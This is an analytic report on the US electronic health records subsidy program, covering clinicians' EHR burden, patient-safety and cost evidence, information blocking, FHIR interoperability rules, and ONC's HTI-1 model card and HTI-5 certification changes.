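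Doctors reported a bigger change than the logs of their time showed. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 87 primary care doctors at UCSF for *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*. Eighty-four percent said they spent less time and effort documenting the "review of systems", a checklist of symptoms by body part, and 41 percent said the same of the history and examination. In the logs, median time on notes fell from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes a visit, a drop that could be due to chance. The doctors who reported relief were not the ones whose logged time had fallen.

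Both results could be right. Writing a paragraph takes less effort when the doctor isn't also checking it against billing rules, and she may spend the time she saves on something more useful. More than a quarter of the UCSF doctors said they now spent more time on their assessment and plan, the part of the note that explains what is wrong and what to do about it. But UCSF had trained its doctors on the new rules, and the survey asked them directly whether the rules had helped, which probably encouraged some to say yes. An agency would have judged the reform a failure from the logs alone and a success from the survey alone.

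Notes have stayed long, which weakens the billing explanation but does not disprove it, because a rule can create habits that outlast it. One family doctor wrote in FPM (2022), a journal of practice management, that her notes hardly changed for the first few months after the rules changed because she feared an audit, and that she was only gradually trimming them. Hospitals also build note templates around billing requirements, and someone has to update them when the requirements change. The effects of meaningful use may also have outlasted its rules. CMS dropped several data-entry measures in 2015, but vendors did not have to remove the boxes they had added for them.

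### Local setup, messages and haste

How well hospitals set up the software they buy can vary. In *EMR usability and patient safety*, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,933 doctors in Switzerland, which had no meaningful use program. Half did not think their EHR helped them work efficiently, and 56 percent did not think it made care safer.

The researchers then compared the ratings that 556 doctors at 18 hospitals gave to seven products. Differences between products accounted for 38 percent of the variation in scores, differences between hospitals with the same product for 51 percent, and differences between individual doctors for 11 percent. The estimates are rough because there were so few hospitals, and the hospital share could be anywhere from 28 to 74 percent. That share also includes the effects of anything else that varies between hospitals, such as training or slow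 computers. Still, it is hard to blame a vendor or a federal rule for a problem that half of the hospitals using the same product don't have.

Ratings outside the United States were not much better. Schwappach and colleagues cite a median usability score of 53 among British emergency doctors and an average of 66 among German eye doctors. The German scores ranged from 32 to 87 depending on the product, and 87 is about the score of a microwave oven. Poor usability is therefore common even in countries without the American subsidy program, though some products are easy to use.

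Messages are a growing part of the work. American clinicians in Holmgren's 2021 comparison received 33.8 messages a day, compared with 12.8 elsewhere. In *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records* (2023), the typical primary care doctor spent 36 minutes in the EHR per visit, nearly eight of them on the inbox. *Differences in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity* (2025) reports that total EHR time per eight scheduled hours rose by 12 and 16 percent at two academic medical centers after the COVID-19 pandemic began, with the largest change in clinical communication.

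Meaningful use helped open this channel through Stage 2's requirements for online records and secure messages. But CMS relaxed both requirements in 2015, so the increase after 2020 must have other causes. The shift to remote care is an obvious candidate.

The speed of the rollout also affected clinicians. *Assessing Electronic Health Record (EHR) Use during a Major EHR Transition* reports that when the Department of Veterans Affairs began replacing its old EHR with Cerner's, staff said a five-minute task at first took 45 minutes and later settled at 25. Their difficulties lasted up to a year. Swiss doctors who had used their EHR for more than a year also rated it higher than those who had not. A hasty installation therefore makes for a bad first year, and HITECH's deadlines put many hospitals through that year at the same time.

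A learning curve does not explain why American doctors still gave their software failing grades in 2017, when most had used an EHR for years. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* (2026) also reports a pattern that a learning curve does not fit: at a hospital in Edmonton, Canada, specialists' after-hours EHR time rose between 2019 and 2022 after a new system arrived. If haste did lasting harm in the United States, it was probably by pushing hospitals to buy immature products and vendors to neglect screen design.

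*Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* gives another reason why blame is hard to divide neatly. The subsidy coincided with the Affordable Care Act, under which the government tied more payment to measured quality. Both needed doctors to enter structured data, so the same field could serve a meaningful use measure and a payment formula. Some doctors closed appointment slots to catch up on notes.

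### How much to blame on the program

By the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, a little over a quarter of the American doctors who would have an EHR by 2019 would have it because of the subsidy. The rest would have had one anyway, so for them the subsidy could only change when they got an EHR, which one they got, and what they had to do with it.

Comparison with other countries gives a rough ceiling on how much time the program added to clinicians' use of electronic records. Clinicians outside the United States, who had no meaningful use rules to satisfy, spent 59 minutes a day in Epic, compared with 90 minutes for American clinicians. The 31-minute difference reflects everything distinctive about American medicine, including billing rules, lawsuits and message volume as well as meaningful use. The program's share is probably well under half an hour a day, and some of that is prescribing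 that doctors used to do by hand.

This ceiling could be too low. Epic is an American company, and its foreign customers may have received screens that American rules had already shaped. In that case the program added minutes in both groups, and the comparison misses them. The ceiling also counts only minutes, so it leaves out the frustration of using a badly designed product. Nobody has measured how much the certification deadlines lowered usability scores.

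The program is responsible for rushed adoption, for the data entry it required, and for certifying products without checking whether doctors could work in them comfortably. It is not responsible for billing rules that predate it, the way each hospital set up its software, or the buildup of messages after 2020. Nor is it responsible for most burnout, since usability explains little of it.

CMS could have measured its own contribution fairly cheaply. A survey the size of Melnick's estimates the average usability score to within about 1.5 points, and two such surveys would reliably detect a change of about three points. CMS could have run one in 2010 and repeated it every two years, in the eligible hospitals and in the rehabilitation and psychiatric hospitals that Congress left out. Without a 2010 score, nobody can tell whether the 2017 score of 45.9 was a decline or an improvement.

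## Judging the effect on patients and spending

Whether EHRs made patients safer or care cheaper is harder to measure than whether doctors liked them. A hospital's death rate also depends on how sick its patients are and on everything else the hospital changes. Economists therefore usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in outcomes at hospitals that installed the software with the change over the same period at hospitals that installed it in other years.

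### Deaths and readmissions

Agha (2014), in *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality*, applied this method to 2.5 million Medicare admissions at 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. Deaths, readmissions and adverse drug events (injuries from medication) hardly changed after adoption. An earlier version, Agha (2011), in *Essays on Health Economics and Technology Adoption*, estimates the change in the death rate at −0.03 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.30. For a hospital with 1,000 Medicare admissions a year, that interval runs from about four fewer deaths to three more. These results rule out a large improvement but not a small one. The study covers software that hospitals bought before the HITECH Act.

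Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, studied 2008 to 2013, when the subsidy was speeding up adoption. They examined deaths within 30 days among patients aged 65 and over with any of 15 common conditions at 3,249 hospitals. They counted how many basic EHR functions each hospital had and for how long, rather than just whether it had an EHR. In 2008, each function was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function per year. Each function that a hospital added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year.

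The average hospital started with 5.7 EHR functions and 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions, according to MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates*. On these figures, it initially had 0.63 more deaths per 100 admissions than a hospital with no functions. Its rate then improved by 0.51 a year relative to that hospital's, so the two would have been equal after about 15 months. After five years, the average hospital would have had 1.9 fewer deaths per 100 admissions, or about one death in seven, without counting any functions it added along the way.

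That is a surprisingly large effect, about five times the biggest improvement in Agha's interval. The software may have improved, and hospitals may have learned to use it. But UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018) reports that small and non-teaching hospitals gained the most, and that the researchers suggested the EHR may have prompted broader efforts to improve quality there. If so, those efforts account for some of the lives saved.

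The early harm in this study is uncertain too, because the 0.11 figure compares different hospitals in 2008 rather than the same hospitals before and after adoption. A randomized trial of electronic prescribing for children in hospital, *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, gives firmer evidence that the first weeks are dangerous. In the first 70 days, the rate of potential adverse drug events (errors that could have injured a child) rose by 62 percent, although the overall rate of clinical prescribing errors hardly changed.

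Some patients seem to benefit more than others, but researchers disagree about which. *Health information technology and patient outcomes* (McCullough, Parente and Town, 2016) found lower mortality among the most complex Medicare patients and credited better communication among the many people who treat each one. *Information Technology and Patient Health* (Freedman, Lin and Prince, 2015) found fewer safety problems mainly in simpler cases and credited decision support. Both could be right, since alerts can prevent routine mistakes, while patients with several failing organs need their doctors to coordinate. The studies also measured different outcomes, deaths in the first and mostly avoidable complications in the second.

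One of the larger reported benefits is a reduction in newborn deaths. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that a 10 percent increase in EHR adoption was associated with 3 percent fewer of these deaths between 1995 and 2006, according to Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*. Hospitals that buy EHRs might be improving in other ways, so Miller and Tucker also used changes in state privacy laws to separate out the effect of the software. Tougher laws made hospitals less likely to adopt EHRs and have no obvious effect on newborns except through the software. The benefit remained, though the estimate was less precise.

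Studies in medical journals report better results than studies by economists. In one review that Bronsoler and his colleagues describe, 30 of 37 papers found a significant benefit and none found harm. But the typical medical study compares hospitals that have the software with hospitals that don't, which can mislead because the two groups may differ in other ways. *Electronic Health Record Functions Differ Between Best and Worst Hospitals* (2011) found that the hospitals that gave the best care in 2006 had more EHR functions in 2009, but were also larger and more often teaching hospitals. After adjustment for such differences, most of the gaps in EHR functions were no longer statistically significant.

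### Entering dangerous orders on purpose

A more direct way to judge an EHR is to test whether it catches dangerous orders. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers to compare hospitals on safety, runs such a test every year. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live EHR, with their ages, allergies, diagnoses and lab results. A clinician then orders drugs that would harm them and records whether the software warns her or blocks the order. Experts drew almost all of the orders from real cases in which patients were injured or died.

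Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of orders, so typing 16 drug codes into the software, as eClinicalWorks did to pass certification, would not work here. Each set includes some safe orders, and a hospital fails if its software warns about too many of them or if it takes more than six hours to finish the test.

In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) analyzed the scores of 2,314 hospitals. The average hospital caught 53.9 percent of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6 percent in 2018. Hospitals did well on simple checks, such as whether a patient is allergic to a drug (98.4 percent in 2018), but badly on checks that compare a drug with the patient's condition. Only a third of the orders that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis drew a warning.

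The number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 to 1,812 over those years, so the trend reflects both improvement and a change in which hospitals took part. Hospitals that volunteer for a safety test are probably more careful than average, so the national score may well be lower. Recent scores are around 75 percent, and nearly 3,000 hospitals took part in 2024.

Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) presents the results more favorably, reporting that 90 percent of hospitals met its standard for computerized ordering in 2025, up from 66 percent in 2018. But according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the standard if clinicians enter at least 85 percent of inpatient medication orders by computer and the software catches at least 60 percent of the dangerous orders in a test.

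The test measures warnings and does not count injuries. Leung and colleagues (2013) found that each 5 percent increase in the score was associated with 43 percent fewer preventable adverse drug events. If that held nationally, the rise in scores between 2009 and 2018 would have prevented almost three quarters of these injuries, which is hard to believe. Hospitals with high scores probably also prevent injuries in other ways.

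### The hospital's own settings

Even if every hospital in these studies had a certified EHR, they could still have missed a third of the orders, because certification covers the product before anyone installs it. The warnings usually come from a drug database that the hospital buys from another company and connects to its EHR. The hospital decides which warnings its doctors see. It can hide warnings about drug interactions below a chosen severity, set how far a dose must exceed the recommended one before a warning appears, and turn off warnings about duplicate drugs for whole classes of medicine.

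*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* measured how much is lost along the way. The researchers ran Leapfrog's test on one such database, Medi-Span, with every warning switched on, and compared the result with the 2018 scores of hospitals that used it:

| Type of dangerous order | Database with all warnings on | Average hospital using it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
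| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Wrong for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Wrong for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Wrong route, such as injection instead of tablet | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |
| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |

In each category, some hospitals scored 0 percent and others 100.

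Turning on every warning would not solve the problem. Suppose a hospital's doctors place 5,000 drug orders a day, and the full database warns about 1,500 of them, of which 15 are dangerous. The doctors must dismiss 99 warnings for each one that matters, and they will soon start dismissing the important ones too. A hospital that hides minor warnings may be protecting its patients, but it can easily hide important warnings as well.

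Some warnings also fail for lack of information. The database can recognize a drug that harms a fetus, but the warning appears only if the patient's record says she is pregnant, and most hospitals have trouble keeping that entry up to date. Removing a dangerous option from the ordering menu can work better than a warning. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is safe when injected into a vein but usually fatal when injected into the spinal fluid. Some hospitals let doctors order it only for the vein, which may explain why hospitals do better than the database at preventing orders for the wrong route.

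The choice of EHR vendor made little difference to hospitals' scores. Among the 358 hospitals that used the Medi-Span database between 2017 and 2019, vendor explained about 0.1 percent of the variation. Two of the researchers work for the database's maker, which has an interest in blaming hospitals' settings rather than its product. But the national study by Classen and colleagues, which covered many databases, found that vendor explained only 9.9 percent of the variation, and at least one hospital using each of the leading products got a perfect score.

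A vendor could make it easy or hard for a hospital to notice that a warning is off. If all vendors made it hard, comparing them would not reveal the problem. Scores also varied within groups of hospitals that used the same software. In 2024, they ranged from 26 to 89 percent within one group of 16 hospitals that shared an EHR and a drug database, and from 69 to 93 percent within another group of 17.

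### What safety reports miss

Poor usability could harm patients if doctors miss a warning or pick the wrong line in a crowded menu. Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023), in *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*, compared 5,689 physicians' ratings of their EHRs with the Leapfrog safety scores of their 112 hospitals. Each additional point on the five-point rating scale was associated with a safety score 1.1 percentage points higher, a tiny difference given that hospitals' scores ranged from 30 to 97 percent. The researchers suspect that hospitals that put more effort into setting up their systems have both more satisfied doctors and better scores. They also cite a review showing that few usability studies examined safety.

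Hospitals also collect reports that staff file when something goes wrong. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* describes a large academic health system where reports about children's medication rose fivefold after it switched EHRs, then returned to their earlier level within three months. Staff may have made more errors, as the children's trial would suggest, or they may have reported more because they were watching the new system closely. The same review describes a study of Medicare data that found no link between switching EHRs and a standard set of patient injuries.

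Safety reports cannot show how often software harms patients, because they leave out the orders that went well and the errors nobody noticed. Missing warnings are especially hard to report. If a doctor orders a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys and no warning appears, she won't know that one should have appeared. A nurse may later report the overdose but probably won't mention that the kidney warning was off. Staff can also blame the screen for a mistake caused more by short staffing. The reports still help find specific faults, such as two similar doses next to each other on a menu, which a hospital can fix without knowing how common they are.

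### What paper records could not do

With computerized ordering, clinicians no longer have to guess at handwriting or faint decimal points. In the children's trial, procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, fell by 35 percent over 70 days, while more dangerous errors rose. In early studies at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, computerized ordering cut serious medication errors by 55 percent, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days, and later by 88 percent, according to the Leapfrog factsheet. Much of the early evidence comes from a few hospitals that wrote their own software and could keep adjusting it. A hospital that installed a commercial product to meet a deadline could not expect the same results.

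Decision support may also make care fairer. Ganju and colleagues (2020), cited by Bronsoler and colleagues, compared the treatment of Black and white patients with complicated diabetes before and after hospitals adopted decision support. Afterwards, Black patients were more likely to have a procedure that restores blood flow to the leg and less likely to have the leg amputated. They did not need more amputations later, so doctors had not merely postponed them.

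Patients gained too, although most never logged in to read their records online. The benefit is much larger than average for a seriously ill patient who wants to check a test result before seeing a specialist.

Common codes for drugs and tests are less visible, but they spare pharmacies from interpreting drug names, let software plot blood tests from two hospitals on one chart, and allow a safety check written in one hospital to work in another. The HITECH Act probably deserves more credit for these codes than for the adoption of electronic records, because a hospital gains little from using a code that its neighbors don't.

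The codes also help researchers, who can study hundreds of thousands of patients without reading their charts. In *The RAND health IT study redux*, the Congressional Budget Office called research that compares treatments a significant and relatively unexamined benefit. But an EHR contains only the care its owner gave. Madden and colleagues (2016), cited by Marlow, compared the EHR of a large Massachusetts practice with insurance claims. The EHR was missing 60 percent of the days on which patients with depression had outpatient mental health care, and 89 percent of acute psychiatric services. A researcher using those records alone would greatly underestimate the care these patients received.

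### The savings that were forecast

RAND forecast that EHRs could save about $80 billion a year, and *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad 2005) put the costs at about $10 billion a year. Hillestad told the Senate Finance Committee that his models assumed 90 percent of providers would not only have EHRs but also exchange records and reorganize their work around the software. The study's sponsors included Cerner and GE Healthcare, which sold EHRs, according to Health Imaging.

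Eight years later, Kellermann and Jones (2013) reviewed the forecast for RAND. They found that care was only marginally better, if at all, and that national health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. They blamed poor sharing of information, reluctant clinicians, and payment rules that still rewarded providing more services.

The growth in spending is weak evidence against the forecast. Even if EHRs had saved $80 billion a year, spending could still have grown by $800 billion for other reasons. The subsidy was also only two years old in 2013, and RAND had expected the full savings only after 15 years, according to Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005).

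Studies of individual hospitals are a better test, and they do not find the savings either. Agha found that billed charges rose by 1.3 percent after adoption, with no savings five years later. If the software had no effect, a result that size would turn up by chance about one time in 18. *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* summarizes a study by Dranove and colleagues, which found that hospitals' own costs rose after adoption. Costs then fell after three years in places with plenty of technical expertise to hire, but were still higher after six years elsewhere. A subsidy that pushed every hospital to install software at once probably made that expertise scarcer.

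Savings may exist in narrower areas. *Will Meaningful Use Electronic Medical Records Reduce Hospital Costs?* used 2010 data from Florida and found fewer adverse drug events and lower costs in hospitals that had the five medication functions required for meaningful use. But these hospitals had chosen to install the functions before the payments began, so they may have been better run than the others.

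The Congressional Budget Office had doubted RAND's figure but still expected EHRs to lower other medical spending. For that reason, Agha writes, it estimated the net cost of the incentives at $19 billion over nine years, although Medicare and Medicaid would pay out $30 billion. If she is right that EHRs did not lower spending, the program cost taxpayers up to $11 billion more than Congress was told.

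### Upcoding or better records

Higher bills do not prove that EHRs led to upcoding, which means billing for more complex or costly care than the patient received. Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for each stay, depending on the diagnoses. Suppose it pays $7,000 for a patient with pneumonia and $10,000 if the patient also has acute kidney failure. A doctor using paper records might treat both conditions but record only the pneumonia. If an EHR prompts her to record the kidney failure too, the hospital receives an extra $3,000 that it is owed. If the patient's kidneys are fine and she records kidney failure anyway, the hospital receives $3,000 that it is not owed, but Medicare receives identical claims in both cases.

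Ganju and colleagues (2021) looked for indirect signs of inflated billing at hospitals in Florida, Arizona, Maryland and Kentucky from 2004 to 2013. They found that after hospitals adopted computerized ordering, their records showed sicker patients, but only at hospitals outside Medicare's Recovery Audit Program, which checks for inflated bills (as reported by Bronsoler and his colleagues). If the software had only helped hospitals record real illnesses more fully, the audited hospitals' records should have shown sicker patients too. But hospitals that expect an audit may also leave out true diagnoses that are hard to defend.

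Two other studies do not support the claim that upcoding was widespread. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) found no significant difference between hospitals that adopted EHRs and others in how sick their patients appeared or in what Medicare paid. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology*, followed 309 California hospitals from 2009 to 2015 and found that more health technology was associated with patients who appeared less sick, which they attribute to more accurate coding. Some hospitals probably used the software to upcode where nobody was checking, but upcoding does not seem to have been common enough to explain why the savings never appeared.

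An auditor could compare the claim with the chart, but EHRs have made charts less reliable evidence. Most of the text in American notes comes from templates and copying, so a note can describe an examination that never took place. Lab results are less prone to this kind of error. A patient with acute kidney failure, for example, should have abnormal levels of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. Most hospitals now store lab results under common codes, so Medicare could check creatinine levels without reading the note.

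## Correcting the program after the money was spent

RAND's savings forecast assumed that doctors and hospitals would exchange records, but the program fell furthest short on exchange. Congress and ONC did not seriously take up the problem until 2015 and 2016, when most hospitals had already bought their software and CMS had paid out most of the money. The government could no longer attach better conditions to those payments, so it had to get the owners and vendors of installed systems to change.

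### The cost of leaving a vendor

A hospital choosing in 2011 between two EHRs that each cost $10 million to install would pick the one worth $800,000 a year more in doctors' time and prevented errors. If it already owned the worse one, perhaps because the better one did not exist in 2011, switching would cost another $10 million. Spread over the new system's life of about ten years, that is $1 million a year to gain $800,000 a year, so the hospital would keep the worse one. Its vendor could let the product fall behind by up to $1 million a year in value, or raise its fees by as much, before leaving made financial sense.

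The example leaves out that switching systems can slow staff for up to a year. A hospital also has to move its old charts, which costs more if its vendor makes exporting them difficult.

The number of vendors grew quickly in the early years, but most hospitals now use one of a few. KLAS Research, a firm that tracks hospital software contracts, put Epic's share of acute care hospitals at 42.3 percent at the end of 2024, Oracle Health's (formerly Cerner) at 22.9 percent and Meditech's at 14.8 percent. Economists measure market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. The total for these three firms alone is about 2,530, and American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

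The subsidy is only one possible cause of the concentration among EHR vendors. Hospitals have merged, and a merged system usually wants one EHR. Hospitals that share a vendor can also exchange records more easily. Hospitals that switch vendors have mostly moved to Epic, so they are not completely locked in, and some of the concentration may reflect a product they prefer.

Certification probably contributed too, because the work it requires doesn't depend on a vendor's size. The invented vendor with ten engineers spent 8,000 of its 15,000 engineering hours meeting a new edition of the criteria. The same work would take about half a percent of the 1.5 million hours available to a vendor with a thousand engineers.

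After the bonuses ended, the government could still impose a yearly Medicare penalty on hospitals that were not meaningful users. A hospital needed a certified product to avoid the penalty, so ONC could influence vendors by changing the certification criteria.

### Information blocking

Congress asked ONC in late 2014 to report on information blocking, and ONC did so in April 2015. The report defined blocking as knowingly interfering with the exchange or use of records without a reasonable justification. ONC had received about 60 unsolicited complaints in 2014. Many accused vendors of charging so much for connections or exports that most customers could not afford them. Others accused hospitals of citing privacy law as an excuse to keep records from competitors. ONC acknowledged that it had little hard data and could not tell how common the practice was. It also told Congress that its certification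 program covered what software could do, not how vendors and hospitals did business.

John Halamka and Micky Tripathi called information blocking a "myth" and blamed missing groundwork instead. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. A vendor that quotes $20,000 to connect a clinic to a laboratory may be overcharging a customer who can't leave, or it may be covering the cost of joining two systems that name the same test differently.

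Julia Adler-Milstein and Eric Pfeifer surveyed the leaders of health information exchanges, which pass records between a region's hospitals and doctors. Half said that EHR vendors routinely blocked information, and a quarter said the same of hospitals. These leaders see refusals first-hand, but some vendors run their own exchange networks, so the leaders were partly judging competitors. The eClinicalWorks employee who did not want to make it easy to extract patient data is stronger evidence of blocking by at least one company. Calling information blocking a myth therefore goes too far, though Halamka and Tripathi may well be right that missing groundwork stopped more records than bad faith did.

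Congress sided with the complainants in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Vendors and exchange networks that block information face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For doctors and hospitals, the law requires proof that they knew the practice was unreasonable, and it lets the health department decide the consequences. The law also barred certified vendors from using contracts to stop customers from discussing faults, seven years after Edward Shortliffe warned ONC's advisers about such contracts.

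Enforcement came slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress prohibits information blocking. |
| May 2020 | ONC publishes the definitions and exceptions. |
| April 2021 | Vendors, networks, doctors and hospitals must comply. |
| September 2023 | The Inspector General can begin fining vendors and networks. |
| July 2024 | Medicare can begin penalizing hospitals and doctors. |

Vendors could not be fined for blocking information until nearly seven years after the ban. A hospital that blocks information can lose three quarters of its yearly Medicare increase, the same penalty as for a hospital that is not a meaningful user of electronic health records. When the health department announced a crackdown in September 2025, the Inspector General had not announced any fines.

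The threat may have had some effect anyway. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports an ONC analysis suggesting that fewer companies impede the flow of records than before, though some may do so often. Better technology could also explain the decline, since a vendor whose software shares records by default has fewer chances to refuse.

### From sending documents to answering requests

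CMS renamed meaningful use "Promoting Interoperability" in 2018 and, from 2019, replaced the all-or-nothing list of requirements for hospitals with a points system. A hospital needed 50 points out of 100 and earned most of them in proportion to its percentage on each measure. Electronic prescribing was worth up to 10 points, sending care summaries electronically 20, receiving and using other providers' summaries 20, giving patients online access to their health information 40, and reporting to public health agencies 10.

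A hospital that prescribed electronically 80 percent of the time, offered online access to 95 percent of its patients and filed its public health reports earned 8, 38 and 10 points respectively. Its total of 56 was enough to pass even if it sent or received only a handful of summaries, so the renamed program still required almost no exchange. CMS later changed the weights and raised the pass mark, which is 80 for 2026. It also let hospitals earn the exchange points by attesting that they take part in a two-way exchange network.

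ONC made a bigger change to the certification criteria in 2020. In the meaningful use years, exchange mostly meant that one provider sent a document to another, so providers could satisfy the rule by sending documents to a mailbox no one read. The 2020 rule required certified software to respond to requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request specific data from another, such as a patient's current medications, and receive it in a usable form. Someone who wants the data starts the exchange, so a sender cannot meet the requirement with a dummy address.

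ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule that ONC issued under its temporary name, recounts how the government came to require a common format for requesting health records. The standards body HL7 published the first draft of that format, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), in 2012. ONC's 2015 edition of its certification criteria required vendors to offer an API but did not specify its format, so an app built for one vendor's EHR might not work with another's. Industry groups then wrote a shared guide for using FHIR. In the Cures Act, Congress required that outsiders have access to records through APIs "without special effort", and ONC adopted FHIR in 2020. It gave vendors until May 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of that year because of the pandemic.

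The first incentive payments went out a year before FHIR existed even as a draft, so Congress could not have required it in 2009. But ONC could have required one shared format earlier than 2020. The 2015 criterion shows the problem with testing a function without a standard, because every vendor could pass with products that still could not exchange data with each other.

Another criterion in the 2020 rule requires vendors to let a practice export all of its patients' records when it changes systems. This makes switching easier, but the old vendor can choose the export format as long as it publishes a description, so the new vendor still has to translate the files.

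The Cures Act also required ONC to collect figures from vendors on how their products perform. ONC's *HTI-1 Overview Fact Sheet* (2023) presents the resulting reporting rules. Under the timetable published with them, vendors submit their first figures in July 2027 (ONC, 2023). Such figures would have been much more useful to buyers in 2011, when they were choosing products.

### The model card rule

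In December 2023 ONC released its HTI-1 rule, which extended certification to predictive tools. Many EHRs now include such tools, for example to estimate which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The *HTI-1 Final Rule* calls its requirements the first of their kind for AI in certified health software and says they should help clinicians judge whether an algorithm is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC-certified products support care at more than 96 percent of hospitals and in the offices of 78 percent of physicians, so the rule reached most of American medicine without the government creating a new agency.

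From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Together they form a model card, a standard disclosure of how a predictive tool was built, tested and funded. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them, they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
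- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Vendors also had to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date.

A hospital could use a card to estimate how often a tool's alerts would be right for its own patients. Suppose a sepsis tool catches 80 percent of the patients who develop sepsis and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. According to the card, the vendor tested it on intensive care patients, 8 percent of whom developed sepsis. Among 1,000 such patients, the tool flags 64 of the 80 with sepsis and 92 of the others, so about two alerts in five are right. On general wards, where 2 percent of patients develop sepsis, it would give 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about one in seven would be right. To foresee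 this drop, the hospital would need to know whom the vendor tested the tool on as well as its accuracy figures.

Like the usability rule, ONC's HTI-1 rule required vendors to publish a report but set no passing score, so a vendor could comply by disclosing that its tool performed badly. The rule also relied on vendors to report honestly. A card with a line for funding would not have exposed Practice Fusion's opioid alert unless the company had filled it in truthfully, though a false entry would have given prosecutors a clear misstatement to charge.

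The American Hospital Association supported the idea at the time. Its director of health information technology policy backed comments on the benefits of "reasonable algorithmic transparency" (AHA, 2023).

### What ONC cut in 2026

ONC proposed a much smaller certification program in December 2025 and issued the final version, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 28 and some on January 1, 2027, according to GAO's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC significantly scaled back its original plan.

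| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed | 34 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left as they were | 19 | 39 |
| The 13 privacy and security criteria | Remove | Keep |
| Safety-enhanced design (the usability rule) | Remove | Keep, in a weaker form |
| AI model cards | Remove | Remove |
| Information-blocking rules | Narrow the exceptions | No change for now |
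| Estimated savings | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, gives two reasons for cutting certification criteria. The agency expects vendors to have more time for what their customers need, and it expects lower barriers to entry to bring more competition. The first reason is the crowding-out argument from the certification years, now made by the agency that wrote the criteria. The second is consistent with the fixed costs of certification, since a small vendor gains far more from a shorter list than Epic does. But a new vendor must also win over hospitals that would have to pay millions to switch, and cutting criteria doesn't lower that cost.

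ONC also wants to rebuild the program around FHIR. *HTI-5*, healthapiguy's commentary on the proposal, describes this as a retreat from the functional mandates of the meaningful use era, with certification focused on how outside programs access the data instead of on what the user sees. Vendors and outside developers could then compete to build better interfaces for the same records. For a hospital with a bad interface, switching to one of these could be cheaper than replacing the whole EHR.

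*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, discounted at 7 percent. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion, so the $1.55 billion in the title is the present value of savings that continue forever. If ONC writes new FHIR criteria in a few years, as it intends to, vendors will have new costs that offset these savings.

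The savings estimate also barely changed when ONC decided to keep 20 criteria it had planned to remove. The eCQI Resource Center's *HHS Releases the HTI-5 Proposed Rule* put the proposal's savings at $1.53 billion, slightly less than the final rule's. ONC may have changed its method between the two rules. If it didn't, the 20 criteria cost vendors almost nothing, which would be a good reason to keep them.

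### Why privacy stayed and model cards went

ONC first proposed to drop the privacy and security criteria because, according to the law firm Reed Smith, most products already had these functions or HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already required them. Most commenters objected, and ONC relented. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) quotes providers' worry that removal would "shift burden to healthcare providers" and that vendors would drop the functions to save money. Small and rural providers worried most because they have the least power to get such features into a contract.

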